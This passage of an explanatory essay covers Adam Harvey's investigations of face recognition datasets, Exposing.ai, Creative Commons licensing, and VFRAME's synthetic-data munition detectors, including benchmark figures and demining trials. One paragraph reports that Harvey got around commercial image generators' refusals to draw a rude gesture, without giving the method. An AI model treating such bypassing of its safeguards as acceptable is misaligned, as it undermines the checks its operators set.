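Conferences have since tightened their rules. In *About Datasets*, Kellenberger advises authors to generally avoid withdrawn datasets, naming MS-Celeb-1M and a Duke derivative, and says that reviewers may not demand comparisons using them. Authors may still use one if they see no other way to make a fair comparison and justify the choice in detail.

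Seven years after the withdrawals, some researchers still use these datasets, though researchers are more open about where the faces came from. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes that most prominent face datasets are no longer available from their original sources but that people frequently redistribute them. *FunFace* (2026) reports results from data derived from MS-Celeb-1M to allow comparison with earlier work, and acknowledges the withdrawal. In October 2026, Dias, Pinto and colleagues, in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, audited MS-Celeb-1M for duplicates, bad crops and other errors, and found that targeted cleaning could preserve or improve the performance of systems trained on it. The same month, *How Private is Private?* used both MegaFace and an MS-Celeb-1M derivative to test methods for hiding people's identities, and acknowledged that the people pictured had not consented.

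*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a much larger collection of images and text, criticizes withdrawal itself as "the path of least resistance" and warns that closing a dataset does little about its underlying faults. Withdrawal also limits outside scrutiny, since Harvey could examine these datasets only while he could download them. Google reportedly had an internal collection of more than 200 million face images, which outsiders could not inspect.

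### Exposing.ai and its Flickr search

In 2020 Harvey worked on a search tool for people to check whether their photos were in a dataset. He was a fellow at KIM, which supported the project through a Volkswagen Foundation grant. From July 1 to September 14 he was a fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, in a research group on inequality and digital sovereignty. That August he showed work from the investigation in the exhibition *Researchers Gone Wild*. Eyebeam, an art and technology centre in New York, gave him a Rapid Response grant, but for VFRAME tools to analyse police imagery. AI Forensics also lists support from Copenhagen Business School's AI REUSE project but gives no date.

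Exposing.ai launched on January 31, 2021 with six datasets, according to KIM. Harvey's partner was the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group that litigates and campaigns against local government surveillance. The group says in *The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.)* that it and Harvey had separately started on the same idea in early 2019.

A user enters a Flickr username, photo address or hashtag, and the site looks for exact matches among the identifiers in the datasets. It does not analyse faces, as The Next Web's *Check if your photos were used to develop facial recognition systems* (2021) explains. Harvey first planned to let people search with their faces, as at the kiosk, but realised that this could return photos of strangers who looked similar. The text search is more reliable, but it finds photos by account rather than by person. To find a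 picture of you that a friend posted, you would need the friend's username, the photo's address or a hashtag. A reporter's search for "wedding" returned more than 103,000 photos, according to Soga TV's *This new tool can tell you if your online photos are helping*.

The site covers only datasets that were public, contained Flickr images and kept the information needed to trace them. It cannot search company collections or pictures scraped from elsewhere, so someone may have used your face even if the site finds no match. A match may not help much either. Casey Fiesler, who studies the ethics of using public data, asked what people were supposed to do once they knew. Harvey recommended making photos private or taking them offline, and planned a form for requesting removal, but neither would affect copies already downloaded.

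### Other people's data and Creative Commons

In the interview about his career, Harvey drew a general conclusion from this work: "Most of what is considered to be AI is other peoples' data." He argued that the term "AI" hides where the information comes from, much as "the cloud" hides the machines. His conclusion describes face recognition datasets accurately but leaves out a lot about AI in general, since the same photographs would have been of little use to the Viola-Jones detector's simple rectangles. It may also apply to synthetic faces, which software makes for training and which *Beyond Real Faces* argues can now match real ones. The software that generates them may itself have learned from real people, and Nvidia's researchers used Flickr photos to train theirs.

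His practical criticism is aimed at Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences. Hackaday's *The Tens Of Millions Of Faces Training Facial Recognition* (2019) reports that at a hacker camp in August 2019 he called for a licence option that would let people refuse to have their images used in training. In 2022 he studied the licences in 13 major datasets for the think tank Open Future. Its *Adam Harvey on CC licensing of AI training datasets* (2022) lists the main problems he found: commercial use of non-commercial photos, biometric use without consent, and missing credits. Open Future was especially struck by how little legal expertise had gone into making the datasets.

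Harvey now advises against using Creative Commons licences for any photo that shows a person. In a passage quoted in HOLO's *Creative Commons Licenses Feed Biometric Datasets, Adam Harvey Warns* (2023), he argues that ordinary copyright does not forbid biometric use either, but it does forbid redistributing the file, which dataset makers need to do.

Creative Commons responded to the wider controversy in March 2019 with a statement by Ryan Merkley, then its chief executive. According to Harvey in *Origins and Endpoints*, Merkley saw a possible public benefit in using openly licensed images for machine learning, and the organisation was not interested in a licence with biometric restrictions. Harvey agrees about the possible benefit, provided that regulation protects faces.

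I would expect a new licence to achieve less than Harvey hopes.

The makers of MegaFace ignored conditions in the existing licences, and other researchers built celebrity datasets from IMDb, which is not a repository of Creative Commons photos. The photographer also holds the rights to license a picture, so the wedding guests in it have no say. Privacy laws such as the Illinois statute protect them more directly. Harvey seems to have moved partly towards this view, because in his 2023 lecture he called for class action lawsuits as well as better licences.

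Harvey has since applied a similar argument to generative AI. In *Anti-Fragile Sycophants*, an essay he wrote in December 2024 and published in April 2025, he describes commercial image generators that would not draw a rude gesture until he got around the restriction. He blames alignment, which he describes as a filter that keeps a model's output acceptable to the powerful and safe to sell. He argues that users who find gaps in the filter are doing unpaid labour, because the company can use their attempts to close those gaps. Alignment researchers use the word more broadly, to mean making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and blocking offensive pictures is at most a small part of that. Harvey's experiment also can't show whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a separate filter on the service.

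## VFRAME and the detection of munitions

In 2017, the year he began investigating face datasets, Harvey started asking whether computer vision could help human rights researchers. He recounts in *VFRAME* that he began with the Syrian Archive, a Berlin group, now part of the organisation Mnemonic, that preserves videos of the Syrian war as possible evidence of crimes. The group held far more footage than its staff could watch, and much of it was distressing. This work led to VFRAME (Visual Forensics and Metadata Extraction), a set of open-source programs for searching large collections of images and video.

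### Searching the Syrian Archive

The first prototype searched Syrian footage for banned munitions. By 2018 Harvey was planning a much wider toolkit. According to *VFRAME*, an early project description from the Austrian art and technology organisation Ars Electronica, the toolkit would classify scenes, search by image and filter out graphic material so that researchers saw less of it.

Harvey founded VFRAME and developed it with Jules LaPlace, his partner on the dataset websites. Josh Labouve did the 3D design, and Hadi Al-Khatib and Jeff Deutch of the Syrian Archive contributed research. An early grant came from the Prototype Fund, which supports open-source software with money from Germany's research ministry.

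VFRAME's largest reported search was a 2022 pilot that found the RBK-250, a bomb that releases many small submunitions, in more than 1,000 videos. Ars Electronica's *VFRAME*, a later entry on the project, puts the archive at over three million videos and about ten billion frames, and calls the task "otherwise impossible". At 30 frames a second, that is about 93,000 hours of video, or roughly fifty working years for one person, so a large enough staff could watch it all but a small group of investigators could not.

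Meedan, a technology non-profit that supported the work, gives similar figures in *Using AI to investigate weapons trafficking and human rights violations*, with around 1,000 videos of cluster munitions and about 3.5 million processed. Neither account gives the number of false alarms or estimates how many RBK-250 videos the software missed. To estimate the number missed, people would have to watch a random sample of the videos the software did not flag. The pilot is good evidence that the software can produce leads on a scale investigators could not manage by hand, but it does not show how complete the search was.

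### Making pictures of rare weapons

Harvey soon ran into a shortage of training images. At the time, an object detector needed thousands of examples, but most munitions appear in only a few videos, often filmed in extreme conditions with poor cameras. He could not collect enough images online, and his research on face datasets had also given him reasons to avoid scraping images.

In 2019 he turned to synthetic data, images made for training. Ars Electronica's *VFRAME* (2019) explains the method. A designer builds a 3D model of the munition from a few verified photographs and places it in a virtual landscape. The software then changes the light, weather, camera and scene, and exports each variation as a training image. The software already has the munition's position, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

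The first prototype used the AO-2.5RT, a Soviet-made submunition found in Syria. HfG Karlsruhe, where Harvey was a researcher in residence, helped print a physical copy. According to 3D Printing Industry, the replicas that VFRAME made for Mnemonic's investigations were hollow and light but strong enough to handle. The team painted or damaged them to match archive footage, then photographed them for training. Doing the same with live munitions would have required bomb disposal experts.

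Training images also have to resemble the footage that the detector will search. In The New Institute's interview *From Syria to Ukraine*, Harvey said he deliberately built biases into his datasets. Most Syrian footage was low-resolution or heavily compressed, so he trained those models on poor-quality images. Footage from Ukraine was sharper, and he was designing the new datasets accordingly. The RBK-500, a related bomb, lodges in the ground and bends its tail fins, so investigators rarely see an intact one. Harvey also had to decide how many fins could be missing before the detector should ignore the bomb.

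In the same interview he said that technology developed for Syria could be "immediately applied" to Ukraine, because Russia was using similar munitions and tactics. This fits poorly with his argument that a detector must match the footage closely. The older models would probably find some munitions in Ukrainian video, but only testing would show how many.

VFRAME won an Award of Distinction, the level below the top prize, in the 2019 Prix Ars Electronica for its synthetic data work. The project was also nominated for the STARTS Prize, a European award for work combining technology and the arts, and for Beazley Designs of the Year at London's Design Museum. Ars Electronica gave it an Honorary Mention in 2023. These awards recognise the originality and possible uses of the idea, not how well the software finds weapons.

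### A detector for the 9N235

*Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (2023), by Harvey and Emile LeBrun, presents detailed test results for a detector of the 9N235 and the almost identical 9N210, submunitions that rockets scatter over a target. LeBrun is director of programmes at Tech 4 Tracing, a non-profit that applies new technology to arms control. He and Harvey chose these submunitions because they have a distinctive shape, with six black tail fins on a metal tube, and were common in Ukraine. A design flaw also leaves many of them unexploded on the ground.

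Meedan describes cluster munitions as prohibited under international humanitarian law. Harvey and LeBrun are more careful, noting that neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, although both are bound by rules against indiscriminate attacks. A detection therefore gives investigators a lead, but they still have to establish who used the weapon, where and how.

Only hundreds of photographs of the submunition were available online, and many were duplicates. In early spring 2022, the VFRAME and Tech 4 Tracing teams went to a military bomb disposal centre in Europe to photograph a real one from which specialists had removed the explosive. They put it on an automated turntable and took about 200 high-resolution pictures. Photogrammetry software matched points across the pictures to calculate the object's shape, producing a 3D model accurate to less than a millimetre.

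VFRAME used this model to render more than 10,000 training images with custom software based on Blender, a free 3D graphics program. The software randomised the scene, lighting, lens, dirt and damage, and people then reviewed every image. The submunition often sticks out of soft ground with its fins in the air, so the team reproduced that pose.

A detector trained on rendered images can learn quirks of the rendering that do not exist in real photographs. Testing it on more renders would give a misleadingly high score. VFRAME therefore also made 3D-printed replicas and photographed them outdoors, some covered in mud. Harvey and LeBrun call this a hybrid approach because the detector learns from both virtual and physical scenes.

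The detector is a version of YOLOv5, an open-source neural network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. VFRAME trained it from scratch, whereas developers often start from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. Because VFRAME trained the detector this way and used almost no online images, it is an exception to Harvey's remark that most AI is other people's data.

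To measure performance, Harvey and LeBrun assembled a benchmark with 2,099 labelled instances of the submunition:

| Source of the images | Instances | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replicas and real, explosive-free items together | 722 | 34% |
| Replicas only | 606 | 29% |
| Real, explosive-free items only | 727 | 35% |
| Social media | 44 | 2% |

The detector found 2,076 of the instances, missed 23 and raised 63 false alarms. Two numbers follow from these counts. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of submunitions that the detector found. The F1 score combines them and is high only when both are high:

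- Precision = 2,076 / (2,076 + 63) = 0.97
- Recall = 2,076 / (2,076 + 23) = 0.99
- F1 = 2 × 2,076 / (2 × 2,076 + 63 + 23) = 0.98

The paper reports the same F1 score at a confidence threshold of 0.641, so the software ignores any box with a lower score. A user can lower the threshold to find more submunitions, but this also produces more false alarms. Harvey and LeBrun suggest that investigators with a million videos start with the matches above 90% and look at weaker ones when they have time. Someone surveying an attack site by drone could start with a much lower threshold, because the area is small and they can zoom in on anything suspicious.

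The recommended version processes 43 frames a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. At that speed, one card would take more than seven years to process the Syrian Archive's ten billion frames, so searching the archive requires using many cards, running a smaller model or skipping most frames.

### What the benchmark leaves untested

The score is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well the detector works on the videos that investigators most want to search, because only 44 instances came from social media. If all 23 misses were among them, the detector would have found fewer than half of the submunitions in social media images, and its overall recall would still be 0.99. Harvey and LeBrun do not give a separate score for social media images, but they show several successful detections in such images, including one of a submunition still lodged in its rocket, so the true figure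 is probably much better.

Another difficulty is that the detector may detect replicas more easily than real submunitions that have rusted, burned or broken in ways the team did not anticipate. VFRAME's replicas derive from the same scan as the rendered training images, and nearly two-thirds of the instances came from images that contained at least one replica. Kunichik and Tereshchenko (2024), in *Determining the effectiveness of using three-dimensional printing to train computer vision systems*, measured a gap of this kind in Kyiv. Their detector, trained on 3D-printed landmines, had a precision of 98% on replicas and 91% on real mines, so false alarms rose from about one detection in fifty to one in eleven. The detector and the weapons were different from Harvey's, so the seven-point gap does not transfer directly to his result. But the experiment is evidence both that printed replicas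 can teach a detector to find real weapons and that tests on replicas can overstate its performance.

Precision also depends on how rare the object is. A detector can make many correct detections on a benchmark full of submunitions, but almost all frames in an archive contain none. If a detector raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, it would raise 10,000 in ten billion frames. Investigators could still review that many, especially since neighbouring frames often repeat the same mistake, but false alarms might outnumber correct detections.

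Outsiders cannot check any of this directly because VFRAME has not published the benchmark. Harvey and LeBrun acknowledge this and warn that without recognised, accessible benchmarks developers "can too easily claim high success rates". They say they keep the images private because realistic pictures of fake munitions could feed disinformation and field photographs could reveal sensitive locations. These concerns are sensible, but an independent body could test the detector without making the images public. Harvey and LeBrun were working towards a committee that would certify benchmark datasets. Neither Tech 4 Tracing's current home page nor the EU's page on its project mentions such a committee.

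The Demining Research Community has since released a public dataset for a related task, from a field in Oklahoma where it buried 150 mines and other munitions at known depths. Researchers can use the field to compare sensors under the same conditions, but not to test how well VFRAME searches social media video. Standardised benchmarks remain limited even for aerial surveys, according to *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), which compares nine types of sensing on a prepared minefield.

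### From video archives to minefields

Harvey and LeBrun designed their detector to ignore a tube that has lost both its nose and its fins, because it would otherwise react to any metal tube in a video. They acknowledge that mine clearance teams would probably want to find such tubes. Investigators who miss a submunition in an archive lose a piece of evidence, but missing one in a field can kill someone. The 2023 score therefore does not show that the detector is ready for clearance work. Harvey and LeBrun described a version for drones as the next phase.

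Russell Gasser, a consultant who has studied demining technology since the 1990s, doubts that such systems are close to being safe. In his 2024 editorial *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, he accepts that a drone with AI can detect a few types of mine on the surface more than 95% of the time. But he calls it "a monumental task" to get from there to near-perfect detection of buried and unfamiliar devices. He had seen the same optimism before, when research funding for landmine clearance reached nearly $1 billion by 1998 without matching breakthroughs. He wants people to judge any system first by its training data and to have independent specialists oversee rigorous trials.

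*AI for Explosive Ordnance Detection in Clearance Operations*, a 2025 review of 100 studies by Kischelewski, Cathcart and colleagues, argues that Gasser's worries about chatbots inventing plausible answers have little relevance because generative AI does not suit this task. The reviewers expect AI to help human experts and consider full automation still a distant prospect. An object detector doesn't invent text, but it can still be confidently wrong, as the 63 false alarms in Harvey's benchmark show. There is less disagreement about testing, since the reviewers also call for standardised data and realistic conditions.

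Munitions can be much harder to detect in the field, as a trial in Ukraine shows. In May 2024 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) invited seven organisations to search two test areas with drones. Crowther and Shepel (2024) report in *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine* that the organisers used real, explosive-free items rather than 3D-printed ones. The main area had 27 items in 1.44 hectares, some of them buried or hidden by plants. A team using only ordinary cameras, the closest equivalent to VFRAME's method, found 78% of the surface objects and 57% of the metal ones. Together, the teams found every surface object but only 60% of the buried ones, even though the organisers had laid everything the day before and freshly disturbed soil probably revealed some positions.

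Crowther and Shepel identify the teams only by number, so their results cannot be used to judge Harvey's software specifically. The results are still relevant to VFRAME's method, because Crowther and Shepel conclude that models trained on larger sets of real images were more accurate and raised fewer false alarms. The competing systems differed in many ways, so this was not a controlled comparison of real and synthetic data, but it is a reason to test VFRAME's approach on real munitions from the air before relying on it for aerial detection.

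Researchers have not settled the matter since. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* that landmine research at Binghamton University pointed to a need to test models on data unlike their training data. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining found field tests of drone sensors promising but still listed buried objects and harmless clutter among the difficult problems (GICHD, 2025). At a technology week in Ukraine in June 2026, Deputy Minister Bezkaravainyi said that "effectiveness must be proven in practice", according to UNDP.

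### Tech 4 Tracing and Ukraine's emergency service

Harvey's partnership with Tech 4 Tracing, which gave him access to a real submunition in 2022, has become his main current work, and he has been the organisation's Chief Technologist since 2025. In June 2022, Tech 4 Tracing presented its technology at a United Nations event sponsored by Belgium and Mexico, according to *New technologies for identifying and tracing weapons*, an article from Belgium's foreign ministry. The ministry, which supports the organisation, suggests using the software to gather evidence for courts, map contaminated land and monitor ceasefires or arms embargoes.

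Harvey says on his homepage that Tech 4 Tracing has been supplying Ukraine's State Emergency Service with software that detects and recognises munitions and with 3D-printable replicas of them (2023–2026). Deminers can also train with the replicas, and teachers can use them to show people what to avoid, without handling anything dangerous.

Other sources confirm parts of this account. Tech 4 Tracing describes the same products on its 2026 home page, including detectors that run on a device without an internet connection. These can keep working in a war zone when electronic interference cuts a drone or phone off from a server. But Tech 4 Tracing does not name the Ukrainian service as a customer there. UNDP (2025) announced a delivery of detection equipment to the service, but that equipment was Mines Eye, an aerial system developed in Ukraine. Harvey's account is credible, given his position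 and his earlier fieldwork in the country, but he does not say how many deminers use the software or what they have found with it.

According to the EU Global Threats programme's *AAAM2*, the European Union has funded a broader project, coordinated by Tech 4 Tracing, to produce a phone app, a drone platform and 100 detectors for explosive ordnance. The project aimed for at least three authorities and five humanitarian or human rights groups to be using such tools by June 2026. The page gives no detection rates from the field.

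The project also plans to partner with police and counter-terrorism bodies, which are unexpected users given that Harvey once sold clothing to hide people from drones. The change is less stark because the software looks for weapons rather than people. Harvey told The New Institute that the same code libraries can serve interactive games or drone attacks. He called war "the worst theatre of technology", but argued that this should not discourage humanitarian uses.

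In February 2026 the project released a study of AI for finding weapons in baggage scanners. *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), the EU Global Threats programme's summary of the study, reports that a shortage of training data is holding the technology back and that outsiders have had difficulty verifying vendors' claims. Tech 4 Tracing could set an example by letting an independent body test its detectors and publishing the results, starting with the one for the 9N235.
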